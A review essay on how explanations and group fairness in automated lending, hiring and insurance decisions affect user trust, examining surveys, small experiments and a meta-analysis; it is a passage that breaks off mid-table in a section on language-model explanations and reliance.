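# Explanations, fairness and user trust in AI decisions, and what firms gain from each

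## What explanation, fairness and trust mean in automated decisions

Lenders, employers and public agencies use automated systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. These systems usually rely on a model, a formula that a computer has fitted to records of past cases and that turns facts about a person into a score. Policy documents on AI commonly call for people to be able to get an explanation of a decision, and for decisions to treat groups fairly. Deepak P, Sanil V and Jose (2021) argued in *On Fairness and Interpretability* that private companies, which build most AI, will tend to put explanations ahead of fairness, because explanations raise users' trust in ways that fairness may not.

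Suppose a lender receives applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and approves 600 of the men and 450 of the women. One of the women it refuses gets a letter saying that her income is too low for the sum she asked for and that she has not been in her job long enough. Both reasons may be true, but she cannot tell from the letter that the lender approves women only three-quarters as often as men, because the letter covers only her own application.

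Letters like hers are routine in the United States. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes a sample refusal notice in *Appendix C to Part 1002* of its rules. The notice is a checklist that includes "Length of employment" and "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

### Explanations

In this literature, an explanation is information a person receives about why an automated system reached a particular decision. The explanations a lender can offer depend on its model.

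An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow directly. The lender might use a table that assigns points for each income band and each year in the job, and approve everyone above a certain total. The applicant could check the sum herself. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that, contrary to a common assumption, a model this simple need not predict worse than a complicated one when the data are meaningful facts such as age or income. Her main example is a list of three rules, using only a person's age and number of past crimes, that predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool widely used in US courts that needs more than 130 inputs.

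If people cannot follow the model directly, the lender has to give a post-hoc explanation, one produced after the decision. Rudin objects that such an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the reader cannot tell which. It may also name the wrong inputs. Because age, criminal record and race are correlated, a model that uses race can imitate quite well one that predicts rearrest from only age and criminal record. The imitation would then attribute a prediction to race, which the original never used.

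According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), US law requires a creditor that refuses credit to a consumer to state the principal reasons. If the creditor uses a credit score, those reasons must "relate only to those factors actually scored." The CFPB confirmed in 2022 that creditors using complex algorithms are not exempt. One purpose of these refusal notices is to discourage discrimination, and an unfaithful notice defeats it because a creditor could list an innocuous reason when the real one was the applicant's sex or race.

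Two types of post-hoc explanation matter most here. Suppose the lender's model gives these invented scores and the pass mark is 640. The refused woman is in the last row.

| Income (thousand dollars) | Years in job | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 6 | 700 |
| 38 | 6 | 650 |
| 52 | 1 | 670 |
| 38 | 1 | 600 |

Feature importance measures how much each input pushed the decision up or down. Shapley values, a method from game theory, are one way to compute it, and *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) suggests using them to tell declined consumers why they were refused. The method starts from a reference applicant, such as the approved one in the top row, and swaps in the refused woman's facts one at a time. If her income goes in first, the score falls by 50, then by another 50 when her short time in the job goes in. In the other order, her time in the job lowers the score by 30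 and her income lowers it by 70. Averaging over the two orders attributes 60 points of the 100-point shortfall to income, making it the leading reason, and 40 to time in the job.

If the reference is instead the applicant in the second row, who also passed and has the same income as the refused woman, the shortfall is 50 points and all of it comes from time in the job. The leading reason for the refusal has therefore changed, even though the model and the refused woman's details are the same. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) explains that the arithmetic guarantees that the parts add up to the gap, but cannot show that the lender picked a suitable reference.

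A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the standard example of an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have got it on £45,000. If the scores in the table rise steadily between the rows, the refused woman would have passed with an income of 46,000 dollars and everything else the same. She would also have passed with five years in her job instead of one. Wachter and colleagues thought it often more helpful to offer several counterfactuals than to look for the single smallest change, since some facts about a person are much easier to change than others. They wanted counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, none of which requires knowing how the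 model works inside. A lender can also combine the two styles. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what legal experts want from explanations, participants saw a rule that accounted for a bad credit rating and, beneath it, the change in the applicant's checking account that would have reversed the rating.

All of these concern one applicant. Even if the lender published its full points table, the table would not show the gap in results between men and women, because that gap also depends on who applies. If the women who apply have on average spent less time in their current jobs than the men, then time in the job is a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected trait without naming it. This may lead to disparate impact, a markedly worse result for one group under a rule that does not mention the group.

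### Group fairness

Group fairness is a statistical property of many decisions taken together. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, observed that many of the proposed measures require some rate to be equal across groups. They differ in which rate must be equal.

The simplest fairness measure compares approval rates. The lender approves 60% of men and 45% of women, a gap of 15 percentage points.

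Equal true-positive rates require something else: among the people who would in fact repay, the lender should approve the same share of each group. In symbols, with Ŷ = 1 for an approval, Y = 1 for a person who would repay, and A for the group,

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = man).

The approval figures don't show whether the lender meets this condition, and the lender itself may not know, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose 640 of the men and 480 of the women would have repaid, and the lender approved 560 of those men and 420 of those women. It would then have approved 87.5% of the people in each group who would have repaid. The same 2,000 decisions would pass this test but fail the one on approval rates. Which test matters is partly a moral question, and Fazelpour warned against treating any such formula as the value it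 stands for. The outcome in the lender's records may also be a poor measure of what the lender should care about.

The four-fifths benchmark compares groups by the ratio of their approval rates. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US agencies issued in 1978 for hiring, so applying it to a lender extends it beyond its original use. In the 2024 edition of the federal code, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the other enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The lender's ratio is 45/60, or 0.75. To reach 0.8, it would have to approve 480 women, 30 more than it does now.

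This figure has never been a legal test, according to Raghavan and Kim in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, though software developers often treat it as one. Courts have found disparate impact when the ratio was above the threshold and declined to find it when the ratio was below. One reason is that the ratio doesn't account for sample size. A lender that approves 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women also has a ratio of 0.75, but moving a single approval from a man to a woman would raise it above 0.9. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance is no longer a serious explanation, because a 15-point gap is more than six standard errors from zero. Even then, the statistics are only the first step in a case under US employment law. The employer can defend its practice as job-related and necessary, and the plaintiff can respond with a less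 discriminatory alternative.

The benchmark's official standing is also weakening. In June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the guidelines' disparate impact framework is inconsistent with the Civil Rights Act. The federal government's personnel office then removed references to the guidelines from its own rules, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The EEOC plans to rescind its part of the guidelines. The official agenda projected final action in November 2026, but the EEOC had not issued a final rule when the National Law Review described the plan.

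### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system, an attitude that researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that trust. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, complained that writers on AI routinely confuse the two, although people can distrust a sound system or trust a bad one. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches what the system deserves. Trust that exceeds this is overtrust. An explanation that improved the refused woman's opinion of the lender but left the gap unchanged might produce overtrust.

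Reliance is what a person does with the system's output. An observer can measure a loan officer's reliance on a model by counting how often the officer accepts its score rather than overriding it. The count is a poor guide to the officer's attitude, because the officer may accept a score to avoid the paperwork of overriding it. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) notes that willingness to accept a model's outputs, the most common measure of trust, often doesn't reflect what people feel, particularly when the model is unfair.

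An applicant who is refused a loan can't accept or override the software's recommendation, as a loan officer can. Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022), in *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, distinguished the users of a system from its subjects, the people it makes decisions about, who are rarely in a position to stop using it. They also separated trust in the technology from trust in the organisation behind it, but cited evidence that when people lose trust in a firm's technology, they can lose trust in the firm too. Findings about loan officers' trust in their software therefore may not apply to applicants' trust in their bank.

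There is a similar gap between fairness as a statistician measures it and perceived fairness, which is how fair people judge a system to be. Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021), in *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*, described loan refusals to 58 people in a pilot. Those who saw only the applicant's details rated the fairness of the procedure at 3.28 out of 5 on average; those who also saw feature importance and counterfactuals rated it at 3.91. The same model had made the decisions in both cases, so its measured fairness could not have differed. (The sample was tiny, and the difference was no longer clearly significant once the researchers controlled for participants' gender.)

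### The argument in four links

Deepak P and colleagues made their claim about trust and the private sector in two sentences of a position paper, without data. In the same list of contrasts, they noted that people can assess interpretability one decision at a time, but have to look at the process or at many decisions together to assess fairness. The two points are connected. If trust depends on what people can see, the lender's letter can increase an applicant's trust, but its approval rates can't, because the applicant doesn't see them. The full argument has four steps: explanations raise trust, fairness raises it less, firms invest where they gain trust, and fairness therefore gets less priority. Each step depends on a different body of evidence, and any of them could be false even if the others are true.

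The claim that explanations raise trust is true only if an applicant who gets reasons for a refusal trusts the lender more than one who gets none, even when she finds the reasons unwelcome or absurd. The evidence comes from experiments with users. Duenser and Douglas found that researchers often assume the effect, but that studies testing it have had mixed results, and that transparency lowered trust in some of them.

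The claim that fairness raises trust less than explanations do is a comparison, so evidence about explanations alone cannot establish it. Of the 172 papers on trust that Duenser and Douglas reviewed, 108 discussed it in connection with transparency and explainability and 20 in connection with fairness, but these counts don't measure the size of either effect. The claim might be true for two reasons. People may not care much whether a lender treats groups equally, or they may care a great deal but have no way of knowing. If the second is right, publishing the figure of 0.75 could change how much fairness affects trust, and the claim holds only while the figure stays private. Deepak P and colleagues seem to have had something like this in mind when they added that fair AI may not raise trust "at least, in the short-term".

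*Firms invest where they gain trust.* This claim assumes that trust brings in more money than the explanation costs, which requires that the people whose trust is at stake can take their business elsewhere. A lender may gain little from the trust of an applicant it has just rejected. Spending on explanations also doesn't prove that firms are investing to gain trust, since a US lender must send its notice of reasons whether or not anyone trusts it more afterwards.

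*Fairness therefore gets less priority.* Even if the other three claims are true, this one holds only under three further conditions. First, explanations and fairness must compete for the same money or staff time. Second, explanations must not themselves make decisions fairer, as they would if seeing the reasons led officers or applicants to find the gap and force the lender to close it. Third, pressure from outside the market, mainly discrimination law and audits, must be too weak to compensate for the lower priority. Testing these conditions requires evidence about what companies do and what regulators make them do, which experiments on trust cannot provide.

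## Studies that compare explanation and fairness directly

In *Fairness and Explanation in AI-Informed Decision Making* (2022), Angerschmid, Zhou and colleagues varied explanations and fairness in one experiment. Explanations raised trust, while a statement that the system was fair did not raise it significantly. This fits the claim by Deepak P and colleagues that explanations increase trust more than fairness does, but the experiment had only 25 participants and did not directly compare the two effects. Much larger surveys have asked people how much they value explanation and fairness, and respondents do not always value explanation more.

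### An experiment that varied both

The researchers recruited university students by email and social media. The students' average age was 26, and ten were women. After two practice tasks, each student completed 18 tasks online. In nine, software at a health insurer set an applicant's monthly payment from age, gender, exercise, drinking and smoking. In the other nine, a medical system used gender, age, past medical expenses and family illnesses to decide whether a patient should be treated immediately or wait for the next available appointment. The researchers made up the applicants, the patients and the decisions.

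Within each scenario, every student saw all nine combinations of three explanation conditions and three fairness conditions, in random order. The explanation conditions were no explanation, a display of feature importance, and examples of similar and contrasting cases. For fairness, students saw either no statement or a single sentence. In the fair version, they read that men and women with a similar profile "were treated similarly", and in the biased version, that "male customers pay 30 Euros more than female customers" with a similar profile.

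The students accepted or rejected each recommendation and then rated their trust on six items, such as "I can depend on the system", from 1 to 4. Another item, on whether the system treated female and male applicants fairly overall, measured perceived fairness. The published results include these ratings but not how often students accepted a recommendation, so they cover trust but not reliance.

The table gives the main results as t values. A t value is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, so a larger one is stronger evidence that the difference is not due to chance. Angerschmid and colleagues made three comparisons at a time, so they required a p-value below 0.017, which here means a t value above about 2.4.

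| Comparison | Trust | Perceived fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance above no explanation | 5.656 | 4.167 |
| Examples above no explanation | 4.080 | 3.701 |
| Fair statement above no statement | 1.953 | 2.281 |
| No statement above bias statement | 3.289 | 5.477 |
| Fair statement above bias statement | 5.428 | 7.774 |

Both types of explanation raised trust, with no clear difference between them (t = 1.619). The bias statement lowered trust, but the fair statement's effect was not significant (p = 0.052). Results were broadly similar in the two scenarios, although in the medical one trust was not significantly lower with the bias statement than with no statement.

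Feature importance, a list of how much each input mattered, raised trust even when students had just read that the system was biased (t = 2.814). Examples did not raise trust significantly (t = 1.336). Feature importance also raised perceived fairness under the bias statement (t = 2.478, p = 0.015). This result is harder to understand, because these students had read that the system treated men and women with similar profiles differently, and they were asked whether it treated men and women fairly.

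The explanation appears to have masked unfair pricing, but the experiment cannot distinguish students who overlooked the bias from students who decided it was reasonable. Gender was one of the insurer's inputs, so students may have taken the display as a justification for charging men more, just as a higher price for smokers seems justified.

The safest summary is that explanations raised ratings of both fairness and trust by roughly similar amounts whatever students had read about bias. Explanations made no significant difference to perceived fairness under the fair statement, but their effect did not differ significantly between the fairness statements, either for perceived fairness (p = 0.405) or for trust (p = 0.296). The study therefore does not show that explanations matter more for perceived fairness in a biased system than in a fair one.

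### How well the comparison holds up

The size of the fairness effect depends on the baseline. Because each condition had 150 ratings, the t values can be converted into differences in standard deviations. Compared with no explanation, feature importance raised trust by about 0.65 standard deviations and examples raised it by 0.47. The fair statement raised trust by only 0.23 compared with no statement, but by 0.63 compared with the bias statement, nearly as much as feature importance did.

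Both starting points exist in practice. If the lender from the earlier example has never published its approval rates, its applicants are like the students who read no statement. On these figures, the lender would gain more from explaining its refusals than from announcing that it treats women and men alike. If a newspaper had already published the gap between women's and men's approval rates, closing it and announcing the result could be worth as much to the lender as the explanations. The students cared about bias once they knew of it, which suggests that any indifference applicants show to a lender's fairness may come from not knowing about its bias.

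Angerschmid and colleagues did not test whether the explanation effect was larger than the fairness effect. They found one effect significant and the other not, but two such results can differ by chance. Their figures allow a rough test. In a balanced design like this one, the estimates of the two effects are uncorrelated, so the gap between them can be judged with

z ≈ (t for explanation − t for fairness) / √2,

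where a z beyond about 2 is conventionally significant. For feature importance against the fair statement, z is about 2.6. For examples against the fair statement it is 1.5, and for feature importance against the step from biased to fair it is 0.2. So the experiment gives some support to the claim that explanations raise trust more than fairness does, but only for one type of explanation and only when people start with no information about fairness.

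Even this assumes that the ratings are independent of one another, as the published tests do. Each of 25 students gave 18 ratings, and the analysis treated the 450 ratings as if they came from 450 different people. If a few students happened to like charts, all six of the ratings each gave to feature importance would count as separate evidence that people in general respond to it. A better analysis would calculate the explanation effect for each student and test whether the 25 results were reliably above zero, or use a model that allows for repeated ratings. This would not necessarily weaken the findings, because comparing students with themselves also removes some noise, but the published p-values don't show whether it would.

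The researchers also rescaled each student's ratings so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. A student whose trust ranged only from 2.8 to 3.0 therefore counted as much as one who used the whole scale from 1 to 4. This is a reasonable way to deal with people who use rating scales differently, but a firm cannot tell from the results how much trust it would gain in absolute terms.

Another problem is that the system had no approval or error rates, and its "fairness" was only a sentence about how it treated men and women. The students could not check that sentence and perhaps had little reason to believe it, whereas the explanation gave them information about the case in front of them. They also read contradictory sentences within a few minutes of each other, which may have made the contrast more noticeable than it would be in life. Refused applicants hardly ever read a plain statement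 of what their bank's bias costs in euros, so the experiment is better evidence about what would happen if firms had to disclose such figures than about how trust works now.

*Effects of Fairness and Explanation on Trust in Ethical AI*, a related conference paper by Angerschmid, Theuermann and colleagues, uses the same data as the insurance half of the journal article, so it is not a replication. It reports an insurance experiment with 25 students, ten of them women, with an average age of 26. The test statistics match those in the journal article to the third decimal (F = 8.446 for the fairness statements and 11.226 for the explanations), which would not happen with separate samples.

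The conference paper is still useful because it breaks down the insurance half further. In that half, the effect of feature importance under the bias statement was not significant (p = 0.046, against a threshold of 0.017), so the finding that an explanation raises trust in a system described as biased depends on adding the medical tasks. Both papers report that trust in the insurer was higher with feature importance than with examples (t = 2.329, p = 0.021), but only the journal article calls the difference significant. The journal article also relaxed its threshold to 0.025 to count the fair statement's effect on perceived fairness (p = 0.023) as significant. None of this changes the main pattern, but the borderline results deserve little weight.

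### What people choose when surveys offer both

Conjoint surveys have much larger samples. In these surveys, people choose between or rate imaginary systems that differ in several features at once. Because the researchers vary the features independently, they can estimate how much each one affects people's choices or ratings. Three such surveys compare an explanation and some form of fairness on the same scale.

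Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 US job seekers to make eight choices each between two hiring systems. A "meaningful explanation" raised the probability that a job seeker would choose a system by 12.8 percentage points, and an independent bias audit raised it by 6.8. The option of asking for a human evaluation from the start raised it by 12.9 points, which differed from the audit's effect at the 0.001 significance level. The explanation's effect was almost the same size, so its lead over the audit is also very unlikely to be due to chance. Having a human involved in the decision (27.2 points) and cutting the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected from 30% to 10% (28.5 points) both had larger effects than the explanation or the audit.

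Wang and colleagues had predicted that the audit would rank below human involvement, appeals and the human option. They reasoned that a rejected applicant can use an appeal herself, whereas an audit spreads its benefit over everyone and does not get her case reviewed again. They did not make this prediction about explanations, but the same reasoning applies, since an explanation also concerns one person's case. *What Do People Want From Algorithms?* (2025), an experiment on government algorithms, found that people considered the algorithms more acceptable when they came with explanations, notices, hearings and human involvement. This fits the reasoning, since all four give the individual some part in the process.

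Respondents in Denmark also gave explanation more weight than testing for discrimination. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, surveyed 1,027 adults from a sample designed to represent the Danish population. Each made 12 choices between AI systems for diagnosis or treatment. Explanation accounted for 27.3% of the total weight in their choices, and whether the system had been tested for discrimination accounted for 14.8%. Having a physician take responsibility for the decision mattered most (46.8%). The system's performance accounted for only 6.6%, but respondents were never offered a system that performed worse than a physician.

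The Danish ranking depends on how good the explanation is. The survey had three levels: as explainable as a physician's decision, less explainable than that, and no explanation. On the survey's preference scale, moving from no explanation to the middle level added 0.57, and moving from the middle to the top added another 1.38. Testing the system for bias added 1.20. People therefore preferred a full explanation to a bias test, but a bias test added about twice as much as a partial explanation. A checklist of reasons, like the one in the sample refusal notice for US lenders, is arguably closer to the middle level than to the top.

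In *Artificial intelligence ethics by design*, Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2022) asked 1,099 people in Germany to each rate eight versions of a system that flags suspected tax fraud, on a scale from 1 to 7. A green tick or a red cross showed whether a version fulfilled each of seven principles. Fulfilling the fairness principle raised the rating by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.57 for explainability and 0.80 for accountability. The gap between fairness and explainability is only about two standard errors, and Kieslich and colleagues concluded that people on the whole value the principles about equally.

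| Survey | What the explanation option promised | What the fairness option promised | Weight of explanation | Weight of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, United States | A meaningful explanation | An independent bias audit | 12.8 points | 6.8 points |
| Health care, Denmark | As much explanation as a physician gives | A test for biased decisions | 27.3% | 14.8% |
| Tax fraud, Germany | An understandable reason for each person flagged | No group systematically disadvantaged | 0.57 | 0.66 |

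The units differ between rows, so only the ratios within each row can be compared. Explanation had nearly twice the weight of fairness in the first two surveys and slightly less weight than fairness in the third. The wording may account for this difference. The American and Danish respondents could choose a system that someone had checked for bias, which doesn't guarantee fairness because a check can find bias that nobody then fixes. The Germans could choose a system that did not disadvantage any group. All three surveys offered the explanation itself. If the wording is responsible, people care about fairness roughly as much as about explanations but discount the usual evidence for it. But the surveys also differed in country, setting and method, and none of them varied the wording within one sample, so this remains a guess.

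A fourth survey doesn't support a general preference for explanations either. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, ran a choice experiment on 11 principles with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia, using medical, financial and educational examples. The three most popular principles overall were privacy, justice and fairness, and transparency, though preferences varied by country and setting.

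Averages like these also don't show how many people care about neither. Carroll and colleagues put 47% of their participants in a group with no particular preference for any principle except responsibility. In the German tax survey, Kieslich and colleagues classed 24% as indifferent, after removing 104 people who gave all eight systems the same rating. If those people were indifferent too, and not just clicking through, the indifferent share rises to about 31%. Of the other groups, the largest, 31%, wanted every principle fulfilled, and one of 15% cared mainly about fairness, accuracy and accountability, but none formed around explainability.

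### Why a preference is not an effect on trust

The argument about private companies relies on explanations being easier to see than fairness, and surveys like these remove that difference. Respondents see "independent bias audit" and "meaningful explanation" side by side and are meant to assume that both are true. A real applicant gets the explanation in the post and may never hear of the audit. If people still prefer explanations when both are equally visible, as in the American and Danish surveys, explanations have an appeal that would remain even if companies published fairness figures. But if people value the two about equally, as in the German survey, any advantage that explanations have in winning trust must come from something else, most likely from being easier to see.

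People may also want a feature because they distrust the system. A job seeker who suspects that hiring software is error-prone has a good reason to choose the version that explains its decisions, so that she can object to mistakes. Her choice would add to the measured weight of explanation, but the explanation she then receives could confirm her suspicions and lower her trust further. The surveys measure which system people would rather face, and someone who trusts neither system could make the same choice.

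Results can also depend on which attitude researchers measure. Kieslich and colleagues summarised several studies by Shin and co-workers that compared fairness, transparency and accountability. Fairness had the strongest influence on how satisfied people were with an algorithm, but transparency was the strongest predictor of how much they trusted it. This supports the claim that explanations matter more than fairness for trust in particular. A survey of general approval could rank fairness first without contradicting that claim.

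People's stated preferences also depend on how researchers ask about them. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in total. When asked directly how important it was that people could understand an AI's decisions, representative samples in the United States and Britain gave average ratings of about 3.7 out of 5. Ratings were higher when the stakes were high and when the AI allocated something scarce, such as vaccines or jobs. In two later studies, participants placed a slider between a completely accurate AI that nobody could explain and a completely explainable one that was not at all accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy. They leaned further when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same conditions in which people had rated explanations as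 more important, although the shift was slight in the larger study of 1,344 people. The studies did not offer fairness as an alternative, so they don't show whether people would be less willing to give up fairness for accuracy.

Their work also casts doubt on the idea that people see explanation and fairness as competing concerns. Drawing on earlier psychology research, they suggested that people ask for explanations of who gets a scarce resource partly to check that the allocation was fair. Some of the weight that surveys assign to explanation may therefore reflect a demand for fairness, from people who expect an explanation to show whether they were treated fairly and who would be disappointed by a letter like the refused woman's.

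Lastly, people may not be willing to pay for a feature they say they prefer. In *Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price for Explainable*, König, Wurster and Siewert (2021) used a conjoint survey of more than 1,000 people in Germany to study choices between personal AI assistants. Respondents valued an assistant that could explain itself, but minor costs were enough to offset the benefit, and the researchers doubted that consumer demand would lead to explainable AI. They compared transparency with environmental sustainability, which respondents hardly valued, and did not ask what people would pay for fairness.

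## How and when explanations raise trust

Across many studies, explanations modestly increase people's trust in an AI system on average, but the effect varies a lot. Explanations can also raise people's confidence in wrong answers nearly as much as in right ones.

### The size of the effect

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical average that gives more weight to more precise results. They found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95% interval from 0.174 to 0.218. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in trust that explainability accounts for, which is just under 4%. This is a larger effect than it may sound, because an experiment with two equal groups would produce the same correlation if an explanation raised trust by 0.4 standard deviations. The students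 in the experiment by Angerschmid and colleagues responded a little more strongly than that.

The narrow interval describes the average across studies, and a single lender could see a very different result. Atf and Lewis estimated that 78% of the variation between studies came from real differences rather than chance (I²), and that the true correlations had a variance of 0.009. If those correlations follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between about 0.01 and 0.37, so an explanation might do almost nothing for trust in one setting and a good deal in another.

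A correlation also doesn't show that explanations cause trust. Atf and Lewis excluded studies that did not report statistics such as correlation coefficients or the reliability of their questionnaires. Surveys that ask the same people how explainable a system seems and how far they trust it typically report these statistics, and someone who already likes a system may rate it highly on both. Elsewhere in the paper, the main result appears as 0.194, with an interval from 0.174 to 0.210. The difference is trivial, but it is a reason not to rely on the last decimal. Atf and Lewis also mostly left out generative AI, such as chatbots.

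### Explanations written by language models

Two experiments from 2026 partly fill that gap. Both used language models, the type of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT, to write the explanations.

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, were concerned that non-specialists find it hard to read the charts specialists use to explain models. They gave a language model images of such charts from seven scenarios and had it describe each one in plain words. Five scenarios, including credit risk and heart attack risk, used models that work on tables, one used a model that reads text, and one used a model that looks for defects in photographs of circuit boards. The researchers then asked 128 people to rate every scenario twice, once with the chart alone and once with the chart and its description.

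The text raised trust in the model's prediction from 3.76 to 4.01 on a five-point scale. The gain, 0.26 points before rounding, was 0.39 times the standard deviation of the changes in individual participants' ratings. Trust rose in all seven scenarios, though the rise in one could have been due to chance. Only 75 participants passed all the attention and honesty checks, but the gain among them was about the same. In an earlier run with 63 people and an older language model, the gain was 0.30.

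Everyone in this experiment saw a chart, which is itself an explanation. The gain therefore measures what plain words add to a chart, and the effect of an explanation compared with none could be larger. But the researchers had also instructed the language model to end its text with how the explanation helps real users and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. Participants in the circuit board scenario read that such charts had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. People might reasonably trust a system more after reading this even if they had learned nothing about how it works, and this was one of the two scenarios in which trust rose most.

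Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, did compare explanations with none. They asked 34 people who knew Python to accept or reject nine proposed changes to a software project, each with a recommendation from an AI reviewer. Participants saw only the recommendation for three changes, the recommendation and a list of reasons for another three, and both of these plus notes on particular lines of code for the other three. Average trust was 3.41 out of 5 with the recommendation alone, 3.77 with reasons, and 3.99 with reasons and notes. Only the difference between the recommendation alone and reasons with notes was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. That difference was about 0.8 standard deviations of participants' individual changes in trust, twice the effect that Truss and colleagues found.

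The version of the advice that participants trusted most was not the one they followed most often. They agreed with 67% of the verdicts given alone, 89% of those with reasons, and 77% of those with reasons and notes. Gao and colleagues suggested that the notes gave people more to disagree with. Every comment in which a participant doubted the AI's reasoning came from the version with notes, but the drop from 89% to 77% was not significant after correction. A programming error also paired some code changes with certain versions more often than with others, so the changes themselves may explain part of the differences. The AI's advice always matched the real project's decision, so extra scrutiny could only lower participants' scores, and the experiment can't show whether notes would help reviewers catch bad advice.

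Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, ran an experiment closer to the lending example, in which people reviewed loan applications with advice from an AI. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 with no explanation, 3.51 with feature importance and 4.22 with an explanation that people could question. But the study had only 15 participants across four conditions, too few to settle much. In a group of four, one person who rates everything two points higher raises the average by half a point, almost the whole difference between feature importance and no explanation.

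### Why explanations persuade

People may trust a system more because they feel they understand it. Truss and colleagues tested this with a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that passes through a third variable and a remainder. Adding the text raised agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" by 0.351 points. For each extra point by which a participant's sense of understanding rose, trust rose by a further 0.682 points. Multiplying the two gives the part of the effect that runs through felt understanding:

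0.351 × 0.682 ≈ 0.239.

Felt understanding accounts for nearly all of the total gain in trust of 0.255 in this analysis. The remaining 0.016 was indistinguishable from zero.

The calculation doesn't prove that understanding came before trust. Truss and colleagues varied the text but could not vary understanding separately. They measured understanding and trust with one question each after every scenario, so a good impression of the text could have raised both answers. They also didn't check whether participants had understood the models correctly, and they acknowledged that a logical-sounding text might create only an illusion of understanding.

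People may also respond to being given a reason, whatever it contains. Researchers can isolate this effect with a placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but gives no information, such as "we refused your application because it did not meet our criteria". Eiband and colleagues applied the idea to AI systems in 2019. The newer experiments on trust did not include placebic explanations, but some of their results suggest that the presence of a reason matters.

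Very different explanations can have similar effects on trust. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared rules, pictures and sentences as ways of explaining Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next. Overall trust rose with all three. With rules, the average questionnaire score rose from 56.4 to 59.9, a gain of about 0.4 standard deviations. The study compared a baseline phase with a phase that included explanations, so some of the rise may come from participants getting used to the system. Their ratings of familiarity also rose.

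The time people spent reading is more informative. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the reasons and notes together averaged nearly 800 words for each code change, or more than three minutes of reading at 240 words a minute. Yet the median time on a task was 130 seconds with all this text and 132 seconds with the verdict alone. Participants had to hover over the code to open the notes, and many probably left most of them closed, but they still gave this version the highest trust ratings. Similarly, participants in the experiment by Truss and colleagues spent only about 5% longer on a scenario when it came with text, a difference that could be due to chance.

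People who overrate their own understanding may trust a system too much, but they may also overrule it. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment at a large fashion company, where employees decide how many of each product to send to each store. Brown identifies the company as Tapestry, the owner of Coach and Kate Spade, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. For half of the decisions, employees received recommendations from a simple rule, a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For the other half, they received recommendations from a machine-learning model that they could not easily follow, which used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays.

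When employees felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the opaque model than from the simple rule. They also made better decisions with it, although the two models performed about equally well. In interviews, employees described inventing explanations for a surprising figure from the simple rule and then overruling it. DeStefano and colleagues called this overconfident troubleshooting, in which people reject a recommendation because they think they understand the process behind it better than they do. Employees had much less opportunity to do this with the opaque model.

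This is the strongest evidence against a simple link between interpretability and acceptance, because it comes from real decisions at a company. But the two models differed in more than interpretability. Employees knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque model, and the researchers concluded that this was a second reason they accepted its advice. DeStefano and colleagues measured reliance, so employees may have followed the opaque model without trusting it more.

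### When the system is wrong

Ideally, an explanation would raise users' trust when the system is right and lower it when the system is wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested something close to this with 308 US adults. Participants answered difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, with the help of a fictional language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half came with a paragraph of explanation, and half came with links to sources. The explanations gave reasons to believe the answer but, unlike feature importance, did not describe how the model had reached it.

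The table shows the results for answers without links. Kim and colleagues measured reliance and people's confidence in their own final answers, but did not ask about trust directly.

| Measure | Correct answer, no explanation | Correct answer, explanation | Wrong answer, no explanation | Wrong answer, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who agreed with Theta | 67.2% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 82.8% |
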